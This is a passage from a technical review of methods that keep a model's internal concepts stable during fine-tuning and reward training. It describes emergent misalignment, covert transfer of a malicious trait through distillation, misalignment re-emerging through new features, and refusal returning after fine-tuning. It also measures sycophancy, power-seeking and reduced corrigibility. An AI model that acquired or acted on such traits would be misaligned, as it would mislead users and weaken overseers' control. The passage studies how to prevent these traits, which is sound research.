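where z₀ and θ₀ are the base model's logits and weights. This works only if training has changed the weights so little that the base model's gradients still describe what each change does. They found that the approximation often fits RLVR models well and that the learned features hardly drift. A model in this state reuses the features it has and doesn't build new ones.

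They attribute this stability to pretraining. They also found that it limits what the model learns from hard problems, and that prolonged training on them can change the representations further and make the model forget easier ones. Starting from the base weights may therefore only slow the drift.

Nielsen and colleagues (2026) cite some older studies in which separately trained networks did develop linearly similar representations under ordinary prediction losses, and they suggest that the early stages of training may contribute to this. Their theory explains why a small KL divergence can't guarantee that representations will be similar, but it doesn't establish how often they differ. They haven't yet tested language models.

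### Below the last layer

The theorems so far cover only the vector passed to the output layer, but researchers often probe the middle of the network. Even identical predictions in every context guarantee very little about the representations there. One layer can rearrange its coordinates and the next can undo the rearrangement, so an old probe on the rearranged layer can fail even if the unembedding is frozen. If later layers don't use a coordinate, training can erase it without changing any output, and then a newly trained probe fails too.

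Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, prove a result for middle layers under an extra condition: the later part of the network must roughly preserve distances. If it stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, then two models with identical outputs have the same middle-layer representation up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error proportional to

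√(2L + L²)

This factor is 0.14 when L is 1 percent, and 1.7 when the later layers may double or halve distances. The theorem therefore gives a meaningful guarantee only if those layers distort distances very little, and Nelson and colleagues write that this condition is difficult to test in real networks. It seems hard for a language model to meet, since Wang and colleagues found, as described earlier, that most directions in the middle layers had almost no effect on the next-token prediction in a given context. Their measurements don't test the condition directly, because the final conversion to probabilities may account for some of this insensitivity. Even when the condition holds, a rotation of the representations can still break a probe trained earlier.

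### Seven concept directions before and after training

The most direct evidence on language models comes from Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. Others added a KL penalty to the supervised loss, with the original model as a fixed reference. The remaining runs used RLVR with GRPO, with rewards for correct answers or for the share of unit tests passed.

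They then measured 15 aspects of behavior that the training did not target, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, flattery and acceptance of correction. Supervised training moved the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points across models and aspects, and RLVR by 1.53. With a margin of 5 points, they classified 18 of the 60 combinations of model and aspect as shifted after supervised training and 3 after RLVR. All three shifts after RLVR were in Llama 3.1 8B, which resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes but made up more answers.

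Two of the models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, also went through supervised training with several strengths of the KL penalty β:

| β | Average change in behavior | Scores shifted, out of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 points | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 points | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 points | 13 |

The penalty covered only mathematics and programming text, yet it reduced changes in refusal and other unrelated behavior. An anchor can evidently have some effect beyond the text it is measured on, because the tasks share weights. The penalty removed improvements along with damage, since it pulls the model toward the reference in either case. Some of the effect may come from smaller updates overall.

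To look inside the models, the researchers chose seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy, stereotypes, corrigibility, self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. For each concept they collected contrasting examples, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, and recorded the activations at the last input token. They chose the layer where the two groups were easiest to separate, computed the average activation of each group, and compared the distance between the averages before and after training:

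separation ratio = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after training / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before training

Supervised training lowered this ratio below 1 for several concepts, notably refusal and power-seeking, while the ratios for stereotypes and coordination changed little. RLVR left the ratios mostly unchanged, and the KL penalty gave results in between. When Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, the ratio for refusal was 0.87 with β = 0.05 and rose to 0.92 with a stronger penalty. This gain is modest and comes from a single example, and each combination of model, method and dataset had only one training run.

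Changes in a concept's separation were correlated with changes in the corresponding behavior. Across checkpoints and models, the correlations ranged in absolute value from 0.57 for coordination to 0.95 for power-seeking. Some of this correlation would appear even without a specific link between a concept and its behavior, because a checkpoint that has moved further from the original model tends to differ more on every measure.

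The checkpoints are also a reason not to infer representations from outputs. During supervised training, some behaviors, such as sycophancy, got worse early and later partly recovered, but the model's representations kept moving further from the original ones. The model would have seemed to be returning toward its starting point to a developer who watched only its behavior.

The separation ratio measures how far apart two groups are. It contains no information about the direction that separates them or about whether the model uses that direction. Suppose true sentences originally averaged (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), and the old probe labels a sentence true when its first coordinate is positive:

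| Averages after training | Separation ratio | Old probe |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 1 | Can't tell the groups apart |
| (6, 0) and (4, 0) | 1 | Labels both groups true |
| (0.87, 0) and (−0.87, 0) | 0.87 | Still separates the averages correctly |

The ratio looks perfect in the two cases where the probe fails, and where it falls to 0.87, the probe may still work as well as before, depending on how widely the individual sentences spread around their averages. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares a base model with a GRPO-trained one more informatively, by tracking the stability of the concept direction separately from the overall movement of the activations. It measures that movement as one minus the average cosine similarity between the two models' activations on the same inputs. Neither quantity would show whether the model still uses the concept.

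Elcock and colleagues' experiments don't establish that the KL penalty kept their RLVR models stable. The RLVR runs used a penalty with β = 0.005, but they also had lower learning rates than the supervised runs and fewer than half as many update steps, and no RLVR run omitted the penalty for comparison.

None of the rewards depended on the model's activations, so any change in how the model represented the seven concepts was a side effect of learning mathematics or programming.

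## Penalties on internal features

Matching a model's predictions doesn't reliably keep its activations from changing, so some developers penalize changes in the activations directly. During training, the model and a frozen copy of the base model process the same input, and the loss rises with the difference between their activations. The penalty can apply to whole layers, a chosen set of features or a single direction.

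Nearly all the evidence comes from supervised training, which changed concept representations more than RLVR did in the experiments of Elcock and colleagues. A feature penalty may therefore have less drift to prevent when the reward comes from outside the model. A reward computed from a probe could cause more drift, because it can act on the features directly.

### Holding every feature

The broadest of these penalties is LDIFS, short for "ℓ2 distance in feature space". Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, proposed it for vision models. They worked mainly with CLIP, a pair of networks that learned from 400 million captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Let Φ(x) be the activations that the image network computes for a picture x, joined from several layers into one long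 vector, and let Φ₀(x) be the same vector in the base model. Over N pictures, the distance between the two models is

d = (1/N) Σ_i ‖Φ(x_i) − Φ₀(x_i)‖²

and training minimizes

L_task + λd

where L_task is the usual classification loss and λ is the strength of the penalty.

CLIP classifies a picture by turning the name of each class into a vector and picking the name whose vector best matches the picture's. These name vectors act as an old probe. Fine-tuning the image network can break the match even if a new linear classifier could still separate the classes. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore used new probes to measure "concept forgetting", which they defined as the drop in accuracy on datasets not used for fine-tuning.

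They fine-tuned CLIP on ten classification tasks. For five of these tasks, the table gives the average change in fresh-probe accuracy on the other datasets, in percentage points. The middle column shows results for an older method that penalizes the squared distance between the models' weights.

| Fine-tuning task | No penalty | Weight penalty | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | −8.73 | −2.11 | −0.29 |
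| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | −6.02 | +1.49 | +2.64 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | −3.75 | −0.85 | +1.32 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | −0.94 | +1.18 | +1.27 |
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | −0.87 | −0.10 | +0.35 |

On the fine-tuning task itself, LDIFS was at most about 0.7 points less accurate than training without a penalty. The weight penalty lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on traffic signs.

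The idea for LDIFS came from the observation that, among six existing fine-tuning methods, those that moved CLIP's features further from their original values also caused more forgetting. With the weight penalty, the features moved away and then came partway back, and accuracy on the other datasets partly recovered too. Mukhoti and colleagues read this correlation off training curves and give no coefficient. The weights moved in much the same way, so the curves alone can't show whether feature distance or weight distance matters. LDIFS helps to separate the two because it let the weights move further than the weight penalty did but kept the features closer, and it usually caused less forgetting. However, in the small network studied in *RL's Razor*, movement of the activations predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did.

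When the researchers applied the penalty only to satellite images, the features for traffic signs and everyday objects also stayed close to their original values. A version that covered only the last layer was much less effective. These 2023 results are from vision models, though other researchers have since tried feature-distance penalties against misalignment in language models.

A small feature distance d guarantees that a linear probe's raw score changes little on average, which a small KL divergence doesn't. If training moves an activation by δ, the score changes by w · δ, so the average squared change is at most ‖w‖²d. The penalty also resists movement in directions that don't affect the model's predictions. The bound applies only to the inputs on which the developer measures d, and it is useful only if d is small compared with the gap between the probe's two classes.

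The second condition is strict. In the toy model, a shift of more than 1 unit made the old probe label every sentence true. If the activation vectors have length 10, a shift of 1.5 units along the probe's direction would have this effect, yet the old and new activations would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

### Choosing which features to hold

Developers can choose more specific targets with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and its weight is the feature's activation. Many features correspond to concepts people can name.

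Features can change a lot while the overall activations seem stable. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), the cosine similarity between activations before and after training stayed above 0.96, but the similarity between sparse features fell as low as 0.557. In a late layer of a model learning to judge whether one sentence follows from another, feature similarity was 0.740 after 400 steps and 0.602 after 1,600, and it was still falling. Part of the difference between activations and features may come from the autoencoder used to extract the features, since a tiny change in an activation can switch a feature on or off.

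Kowsar, Medri and colleagues (2026), in *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest*, penalize changes in a selected set S of features:

E[ Σ_{k∈S} (f_k − f⁰_k)² ], with f_k = max(0, w_k · h + b_k)

Here h is the activation vector, w_k and b_k come from the frozen autoencoder, and f⁰_k is the feature's value in the base model. To choose S, they exclude the features that most influence the new task's loss, then select from the rest those with the highest average activation on the task's inputs. They reason that training is most likely to disturb these features, because its updates act along directions that the same inputs activate.

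A second penalty keeps the weight update mostly within the directions of the task's own features. This penalty alone can't protect the other features, because their directions overlap with those of the task's features. Suppose the update may only move activations along (1, 0), and the autoencoder measures a protected feature along (0.6, 0.8). Moving an activation by 1 unit in the permitted direction still raises the protected feature by 0.6.

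Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned with LoRA (which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights), scored 27.6 on the trivia test TriviaQA without the two penalties and 43.5 with them. Holding a small set of frequently active features worked better than holding all features.

The method leaves two gaps. A feature that is rarely active on the new task's inputs never enters S, however important it is elsewhere. And because f_k can't go below zero, an inactive feature can move further below its threshold without any penalty. Suppose w_k · h + b_k is −1 on the training texts and training lowers it to −5. The feature's value stays at zero, so the penalty does too. But if the same shift applies everywhere, a text whose sum was 2, enough to activate the feature, now has a sum of −2 and leaves it inactive.

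### Blocking features that cause misalignment

To prevent one kind of bad behavior, a developer can penalize changes only to the features that produce it, and only in the direction that makes it worse. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) applies this approach to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers to 29 unrelated prompts from 0 to 40 percent.

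They chose the features in three steps, using an autoencoder with about 131,000 features at layer 20 of the model's 32 layers.

1. They compared the base model with the misaligned one on 44 other prompts, and kept the 250 features that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
2. They added each feature's direction to the base model's activations to see whether this caused misalignment, and pushed the misaligned model the opposite way to see whether this repaired it. This left a shortlist of at most 80 features.
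3. They varied the strength of the push for each shortlisted feature, allowed at most 10 percent incoherent answers, and kept the 20 features with the strongest effects.

Then they trained the base model again with the loss

L_task + λ E[ Σ_{k∈K⁺} max(0, z_k − z⁰_k)² + Σ_{k∈K⁻} max(0, z⁰_k − z_k)² ]

Here z_k is a feature's activation in the trained model and z⁰_k is its activation in the base model on the same text. K⁺ contains the selected features that rise with misalignment, and K⁻ contains those that fall. If a feature in K⁺ has an activation of 2 in the base model, raising it to 3 adds a penalty of λ, while lowering it to 1 adds no penalty. Changes to unselected features are not penalized.

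With λ = 1,000, misalignment fell from 40 to 21 percent and incoherent answers hardly increased. With λ = 100,000, it fell to 2.8 percent, but 12 percent of the answers were incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced misalignment in models trained on six other kinds of bad material, including health advice and insecure code. At λ = 13,000, misalignment in these models fell by an average of 93 percent and incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points. The models also became 4.14 percent less likely to give the bad advice they were trained to give, which is the measure of task performance in these experiments. A KL penalty gave a worse tradeoff between misalignment and task performance.

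Several controls suggest that the choice of features mattered. Penalizing 20 random features did not reduce misalignment. Penalizing the 20 that had changed most, without testing their effects, reduced it only partly, so many of the changed features probably did not cause the behavior. Randomly swapping features between K⁺ and K⁻ also weakened the method. Most of the benefit appeared only once the penalty covered about 13 features, which suggests that no single direction accounts for the misalignment.

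### How the misalignment came back

All of these results come from one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. After two passes with λ = 3,000, it was about 32 percent.

The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features had not moved back in the harmful direction. In the toy model's terms, the anchor held the features but only slowed the change in behavior. The researchers considered three possible explanations.

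The features might have changed meaning during training. The researchers checked whether the autoencoder could still reconstruct the model's activations, and it could. This is weak evidence that the meanings stayed the same, because an autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately even if the model now uses some features differently.

The penalty doesn't reach layers after the twentieth, so those layers might have learned to produce the behavior without the blocked features. To test this, the researchers froze them. In the one-pass runs, this improved the results, and misalignment fell from 38 to 3 percent with little added incoherence. But misalignment still returned under longer training, so its return doesn't depend on changes in the later layers.

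The remaining explanation is that the behavior arises through another path in layer 20 or earlier layers. The best evidence for this comes from activation patching. As the misaligned model wrote each token, the researchers replaced that token's layer-20 activation with the one the base model computed for the same text. Misalignment fell to 0 percent, with no incoherent answers and 2 percent refusals, even though the later layers still had their trained weights. The activations reaching those layers must therefore have carried the misalignment.

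When the researchers repeated their search on this model, they found new features in layer 20 that could cause and repair misalignment. The new features averaged 14 percentage points on a combined score for these two effects, compared with 24 for the original ones. In a further run, the researchers blocked 100 features drawn from the original and new searches. Misalignment was consistently lower than when they blocked only the original 20 features, but a developer can't know in advance how many rounds of searching and blocking would be enough.

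This resembles the toy model's probe score, which kept rising through a second coordinate after the first had settled. The bad advice in the training data kept pushing the model in the same direction, and the penalty blocked only some of the ways it could respond. A reward that keeps favoring a behavior could have the same effect, although the experiment didn't test reward training.

### A corridor along one trait

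An even narrower penalty covers a single trait. Liu, Dong and colleagues developed it in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) for a problem in distillation. They gave a teacher model hidden instructions to be malicious, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student on those sequences. The numbers are not openly malicious, but a student that starts from the same base model as the teacher can still pick up the trait.

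Corridor regularization tracks the trait with a number s, which starts at zero. Although s is called a "probe-space" coordinate, the method computes it from log-probabilities, not activations.

1. The base model scores a fixed set of safe and malicious answers to fixed questions, under both malicious and neutral instructions. Each score is the average log-probability per token.
2. For each question, the software subtracts the average score of the safe answers from that of the malicious ones.
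3. It finds a pattern in these differences that separates the malicious instructions from the neutral ones, which gives a fixed list of weights w.
4. Every five training steps, the student scores the same answers without any added instructions, and the software computes s = w · (ℓ − ℓ₀), where ℓ and ℓ₀ are the student's and the base model's lists of scores.

The loss is

L_task + λ[ max(0, s − τ)² + max(0, −τ − s)² ]

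so s can move freely between −τ and τ. The width τ is one standard error, estimated from how much the questions differ in the base model. Under a constant push a, the toy model's coordinate would settle at τ + a/(2λ), just outside the corridor.

For example, with a single question of weight 1, the base model might score the malicious answer −3 and the safe one −1, a difference of −2. If training changes the scores to −2.2 and −1.2, the difference becomes −1 and s rises to 1. With several questions, a rise on one can cancel a fall on another. The student's activations can also change in any way that leaves s inside the corridor. The method is therefore similar to the KL penalty but narrower. Its one advantage is that it scores fixed malicious answers even if the student would almost never write them.

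The researchers compared the two penalties on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The percentages are averages over three training runs.

| Training | Misaligned responses | Task accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.55% | 99.87% | |
| Corridor | 6.45% | 99.88% | 0.0 |
| KL, strength 0.5 | 26.29% | 99.16% | −0.7 |
| KL, strength 1.0 | 20.06% | 96.36% | −3.5 |
| KL, strength 1.5 | 13.58% | 93.38% | −6.5 |
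| KL, strength 2.0 | 9.87% | 91.11% | −8.8 |
| KL, strength 5.0 | 3.57% | 87.55% | −12.3 |

The corridor reduced misaligned responses by more than three quarters with no measured loss of accuracy. Only the strongest KL penalty reduced them further, and the difference was small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 5.25 points for the corridor and 3.19 for that KL setting).

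The accuracy column measures how well the student learned the teacher's number sequences. A KL penalty toward the base model directly opposes that learning, so the 12.3-point drop isn't a loss of general ability. The corridor can lower task accuracy too. It did so by 3.5 to 4.3 points when the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sequences from teachers that liked a particular animal.

It is less clear that the corridor works by controlling the right direction. In a test with an owl-loving teacher, the researchers also constrained a random direction orthogonal to the owl direction and one built from the same questions with the animal labels shuffled.

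| Constrained direction | Drift along the owl direction | Answers naming an owl |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 15.4% |
| Owl | 0.0 | 2.0% |
| Random | 3.8 | 13.0% |
| Shuffled labels | 1.9 | 2.6% |

The shuffled direction reduced the behavior almost as much as the real one but allowed far more drift. The benefit may come partly from keeping the model's answers to animal questions stable in general.

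A higher malicious coordinate also does not always mean more misaligned behavior. Without the corridor, two students started at 0.55 on this coordinate. One ended at 1.79 and gave misaligned responses 36 percent of the time, while the other ended at 2.17 but gave them only 13 percent of the time. So a model that stays inside the corridor might still acquire the trait. Liu and colleagues leave open whether this would happen with longer training. Their runs made ten passes through the data, whereas misalignment returned after two under BLOCK-EM, but the tasks differ too much to say which penalty stays effective longer.

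### The same activation with a different use

A concept's predictive role depends on what later layers do with its representation, but most of these penalties apply only to the representation itself. Suppose a later layer multiplies a truth feature by 2 and adds the result to the logit of the correct answer. If training changes the 2 to 0, the feature can still have the same activation on every sentence. The feature penalty is then zero even though the model no longer uses the feature, as with the model that ignored its truth bit in the four-token world.

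Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found that behavior can change in this way in real models. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, they removed a refusal direction from five models' weights. Supervised fine-tuning then brought back much of the refusal while reversing, on average, only 0.4 percent of the edit.

Penalizing several layers, as LDIFS does, gives more protection. If a later layer stopped using the truth feature, its activations would change on texts where truth matters, and the penalty would rise. But the final classifier or output layer can still change how it uses the last activations.

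Freezing the later layers keeps the multiplier at 2, but another feature can still cancel the effect of the truth feature, z. If the frozen layers compute 2z − 2u, where u is a feature outside the penalty, raising u by the same amount as z removes truth's influence on the answer. A penalty on only 20 features therefore allows this kind of compensation, even when all the layers above them are frozen.

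Feature penalties and replay could complement each other. The replay loss would rise if the model stopped using truth to predict ordinary text, and the feature penalty would rise if the truth representation moved to another coordinate. Even together, they could miss a model that uses its truth feature to predict web pages but ignores it when answering a user. Only an intervention during conversations would reveal this.

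## Sharing or separating prediction and reward inside the network

The anchors discussed so far all add a term to the loss in later training. The reward gradient still reaches the weights that encode a concept, and the anchor has to outweigh it. A developer can also design the network so that the reward gradient never reaches those weights.

Most of the evidence comes from agents that play games or control simulated machines. These agents usually start from random weights, so they have no pretrained concepts to preserve. They are useful here because their designs range from training every layer on both prediction and reward to keeping the two apart.

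### Extra tasks for a shared network

An agent that learns only from a game's score learns very little while it isn't scoring. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) adds three auxiliary tasks so that its agent, UNREAL, can learn more from the same images. UNREAL uses an image network and a memory network to choose actions and estimate future reward, and the auxiliary tasks share these layers.

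In pixel control, the agent divides the screen into a 20-by-20 grid and learns, for each cell, which actions would change its pixels most. In reward prediction, it looks at three frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of the training examples for this task contain a reward, however rare rewards are in the game. In value replay, it practices estimating future reward on recent experience. Training minimizes

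L = L_A3C + λ_VR L_VR + λ_PC Σ_c L_c + λ_RP L_RP

where L_A3C is the loss of the basic agent (A3C, a policy-gradient method). The other terms are the losses for value replay, for pixel control in each cell c, and for reward prediction, and each λ is a weight.

The extra tasks raised the average score from 54 to 87 percent of an expert human's on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a three-dimensional game of mazes and laser tag. UNREAL also reached the basic agent's best score in about a tenth of the steps. Discussions of auxiliary tasks usually start with UNREAL, although earlier agents had already learned to predict things like whether an enemy was on the screen.

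On three maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues tried reconstructing the input image as the extra task. The agent learned faster at first than it did with no extra task, but its final scores were lower. They suspect that the network focused on irrelevant parts of the image, since the objects that give rewards are rarely in view. A loss for predicting everything an agent sees can therefore interfere with learning to earn rewards.

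UNREAL's tasks influence which features the network learns, but they don't hold any feature at an earlier value. Reward prediction supports mostly the same features as the reward itself, so it does little to support a concept unrelated to reward.

### Two penalties from game-playing agents

An agent's training targets change as it improves. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) found that networks trained on a long series of changing targets often get worse at fitting new ones. When rewards are very rare, nearly all the targets are zero, and the network can end up computing almost the same features for every screen.

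Their remedy, Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR), attaches k extra linear outputs g_i to the last hidden layer and adds the penalty

E[ Σ_i (g_i(x; θ) − β g_i(x; θ₀))² ]

Here x is a screen from the agent's recent experience, θ are the current weights and θ₀ are the random starting weights. The main experiments used k = 10 and β = 100. If one of these outputs starts at 0.02 on a screen, its target is 2, so the penalty is large from the first step. It amplifies a few random features instead of just holding them in place.

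InFeR improved average performance across 57 Atari games, mostly in games where the original agent did much worse than people. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are extremely rare, it let a simple agent that explores by random actions overtake Rainbow, a more elaborate agent, late in training. InFeR slowed learning in some games, including Asteroids. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced this disadvantage and in some games removed or reversed it, so InFeR's penalty had probably been using capacity that the network needed.

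Lyle and colleagues concluded that InFeR works by restraining how the whole network changes, rather than through the preserved features themselves. When they gave an agent the features of an untrained network as additional inputs to its last layer, it did no better than the original agent.

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) found a similar collapse in agents trained with PPO, the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT. PPO stops increasing an action's probability on a given screen once that probability has risen by a set proportion. This limit fails when different screens have nearly parallel feature vectors. Suppose only one feature is still active, and it is twice as large on screen B as on screen A. An update that raises an action's logit by 0.1 on A raises it by 0.2 on B, even if B has already reached its limit. In the worst runs, nearly every neuron in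 the last hidden layer became inactive, and the agent chose its actions with the same probabilities on every screen.

Their penalty, Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), is

E[ Σ_t ‖φ_θ(s_t) − φ_old(s_t)‖² ]

where φ_θ(s_t) is the vector of inputs to the last hidden layer's neurons at time t, and φ_old(s_t) is the same vector in the policy that collected the current batch of games. One version of the penalty also covers earlier layers. With PFO, fewer neurons went silent and the features stayed more varied. Performance no longer collapsed in Phoenix and NameThisGame, two Atari games where it had collapsed before.

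Both formulas resemble the feature penalties in the previous section, but neither preserves what a model learned before reward training. InFeR's target comes from a random network. PFO's target changes with every batch, so features can drift any distance in small steps, as they can under a KL penalty whose reference keeps changing. A penalty with a fixed target, like that of Kowsar and colleagues, is better suited to preserving a concept from pretraining.

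Moalla and colleagues also let the policy share its hidden layers with the network that predicts future reward. Sharing helped in games with frequent rewards, but in Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the shared features and the agent's performance both collapsed. As a check, they hid 90 percent of the rewards in Phoenix, and sharing became harmful there too. A prediction loss apparently keeps shared features varied only when its target varies enough.

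### Which distinctions a joint loss protects

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, turned a version of this idea into a theorem. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a representation of the next observation instead of its pixels. An encoder E turns an observation o into a vector, and a transition network T predicts the next vector from the current one and the action a. Yu and colleagues add a network P that predicts a label p(o), such as the reward. All three networks train together on

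L = E[ ‖T(E(o), a) − E(o′)‖² ] + c L_label

where o′ is the next observation, L_label is the error in predicting the label and c is its weight. Without the label, the encoder could give every observation the same vector. The next vector would then be perfectly predictable, and the representation would contain no information.

The theorem assumes that each action has only one possible outcome and that training has driven both losses to zero. If two observations share a vector, P receives the same input for both, so they must have the same label. T also receives the same input for both, so after any given action the two next observations share a vector as well. The same argument applies at every later step. Two observations can therefore share a vector only if their labels match now and would match after any sequence of actions.

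The experiment used pictures containing between zero and eight objects. Each action added or removed one object, and the reward was 1 for one count and 0 for all others. A reward with only two values still forces the encoder to distinguish all nine counts. If the rewarded count is four, a picture with two objects and a picture with seven both have a reward of 0, but adding two objects leads to a reward only when starting from two.

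| Training signal for the encoder | Resulting representation |
|---|---|
| Transitions only | One cluster for all pictures |
| Reward only | Three rough groups of counts |
| Transitions and reward | Nine clusters, one per count |
| Transitions and a random 256-number label | Pictures separate, but not by count |

When the encoder was trained with transitions and reward, a decoder trained on its vectors could not recover the objects' shape, color or position. Shape and color stayed the same throughout each episode, so they were easy to predict, but the loss did not require the encoder to represent them. When the encoder was trained with the random label, which depended on the whole picture, the decoder recovered the positions and some of the shapes and colors.

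A JEPA predicts its own representations, so it can make the task easier by leaving information out of them. Next-token prediction has a fixed external target, and that target is a much richer label than a yes-or-no reward. But the loss still doesn't ensure that the network keeps distinctions that affect neither the label nor later tokens.

The guarantee is also too weak for a probe, because it ensures that two vectors differ but not by how much or in which direction. A truth coordinate with values of +1 and −1 could shrink to +0.001 and −0.001, or move to another coordinate, as long as the later networks adjusted. Real training also doesn't reach a loss of exactly zero. Even in this small experiment, the encoder sometimes spread its compact clusters into large blobs during training, and the published plots show the moments when the clusters were tightest.

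### Training the encoder before the policy

Reward and prediction can lead a network to encode different parts of the same environment. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, compares them in TurboSens, a jet engine simulator. The engine's true state consists of wear, which builds up slowly, and fouling, a layer of dust and deposits that hides the wear until the agent clears the layer through maintenance. The agent sees only noisy sensor readings, but the researchers can probe its encoder for the true state.

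An encoder trained with PPO tracked the fouling, which the policy has to react to, and discarded the wear. A JEPA encoder trained only to predict recovered the wear better but ignored the fouling. *The Rank-One Corner* (Vakalis, 2026) gives the general reason for the first result, which is that a task needs only a few of the predictive coordinates a world model could contain. A developer may therefore be unable to read wear from a reward-trained encoder because the policy never needed it.

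The researchers then trained the encoder with JEPA, froze it, and trained a policy on top with PPO. On the simulator's default reward, this policy did as well as one trained end to end, and the encoder still represented wear better. They concluded that the two objectives work well in sequence but not jointly. The frozen encoder also works for other tasks, because training a new policy does not change it.

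The policy has to react to fouling, so it is surprising that an encoder that ignores fouling supported an equally good policy. Perhaps the encoder still kept just enough information about fouling for the default reward. If so, the policy might do worse under a reward that depended on fouling in finer detail, because a frozen encoder can't learn what pretraining left out.

### World models that the policy can't change

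The Dreamer agents apply the separation on a larger scale. They learn a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe after each action, and then train a policy on sequences the world model generates. *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on flying small drones, still treats DreamerV3 as the representative design.

DreamerV2, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, shows the basic arrangement. An encoder compresses each image into a state. From this state, the world model predicts the image, the reward and whether the game is about to end, and it learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. Its loss is

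L = L_image + L_reward + L_end + β L_KL

where L_KL is a KL divergence between the state the model expected and the one it infers after seeing the next image. A separate policy network, the actor, then plays 15-step imagined games inside the world model. Its updates change only the actor, and the network that estimates future reward for it, the critic, trains separately too.

Reward does influence the world model's representation, but only as something the model learns to predict. Suppose the model predicted a reward of 0.8 and the game gave none. Minimizing the squared error would lower the prediction toward zero, whereas training the model to maximize predicted reward would raise it. The prediction loss can make the representation more sensitive to whatever earns reward, but it penalizes predicting more reward than the game gives. This is close to the division Byrnes and Demski proposed,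 though their stricter version keeps reward out of the world model.

In simulated robot tasks, DreamerV2's actor learns from gradients that pass backward through the world model. DreamerV2 uses these gradients to find which actions would raise the predicted reward, but doesn't update the world model's weights with them. Gradients can therefore pass through weights without breaking their isolation, as long as the update leaves those weights unchanged.

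The versions of Dreamer differ in how strict the separation is:

| Version | What shapes the world model's representation | What the policy's reward training changes |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | Predicting images, states, rewards and game endings | Separate actor and critic |
| DreamerV3 | The same, and apparently also predicting future reward | Separate actor and critic |
| Dreamer 4 | Predicting video first, then also recorded actions and rewards | Small policy and value heads on a frozen transformer |

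In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested which signals DreamerV3's representation depends on. On 14 tasks, they stopped either the gradients from predicting reward and future reward or those from reconstructing the observations. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients. In the Labyrinth mazes, however, adding a reconstruction loss to the basic A3C agent lowered its final scores, possibly because A3C's policy did not need the reconstructed detail, while Dreamer's policy learns entirely from the futures its world model predicts.

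The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists variants of Dreamer that predict their own representations instead of reconstructing observations. If reward is their only external label, the JEPA theorem suggests that they may discard any information that never affects reward.

Dreamer 4 goes furthest. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, train it in three phases.

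1. A transformer learns to predict video from Minecraft, partly with the players' mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The developers add a task input and small output networks, called heads, that learn to predict recorded actions and rewards. The transformer keeps training on video prediction so that it doesn't lose its abilities, the same precaution as replay in language models.
3. They freeze the transformer and train the policy head on imagined games, together with a new head that estimates future reward. A KL penalty keeps the policy near a frozen copy of the policy head from the second phase.

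In the second phase, the task input can attend to the rest of the transformer's activations, but the video predictions can't attend to the task input, so only actions can change what the model predicts. Without this rule, the model might learn that being asked for a diamond makes diamonds appear.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded games alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Its policy learned to do this with the representation frozen after the second phase. Training the whole transformer in the last phase brought small additional benefits. However, this let reward gradients reach the world model, so the losses for video, the earlier policy and reward prediction had to be kept as anchors. Hafner and colleagues say these losses are needed to preserve those functions.

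### A reward from a frozen copy

Language models usually have no separate actor, so reward training updates the model that writes the text. Prasad and colleagues kept this arrangement in their method, Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), and isolated only the network that computes the reward.

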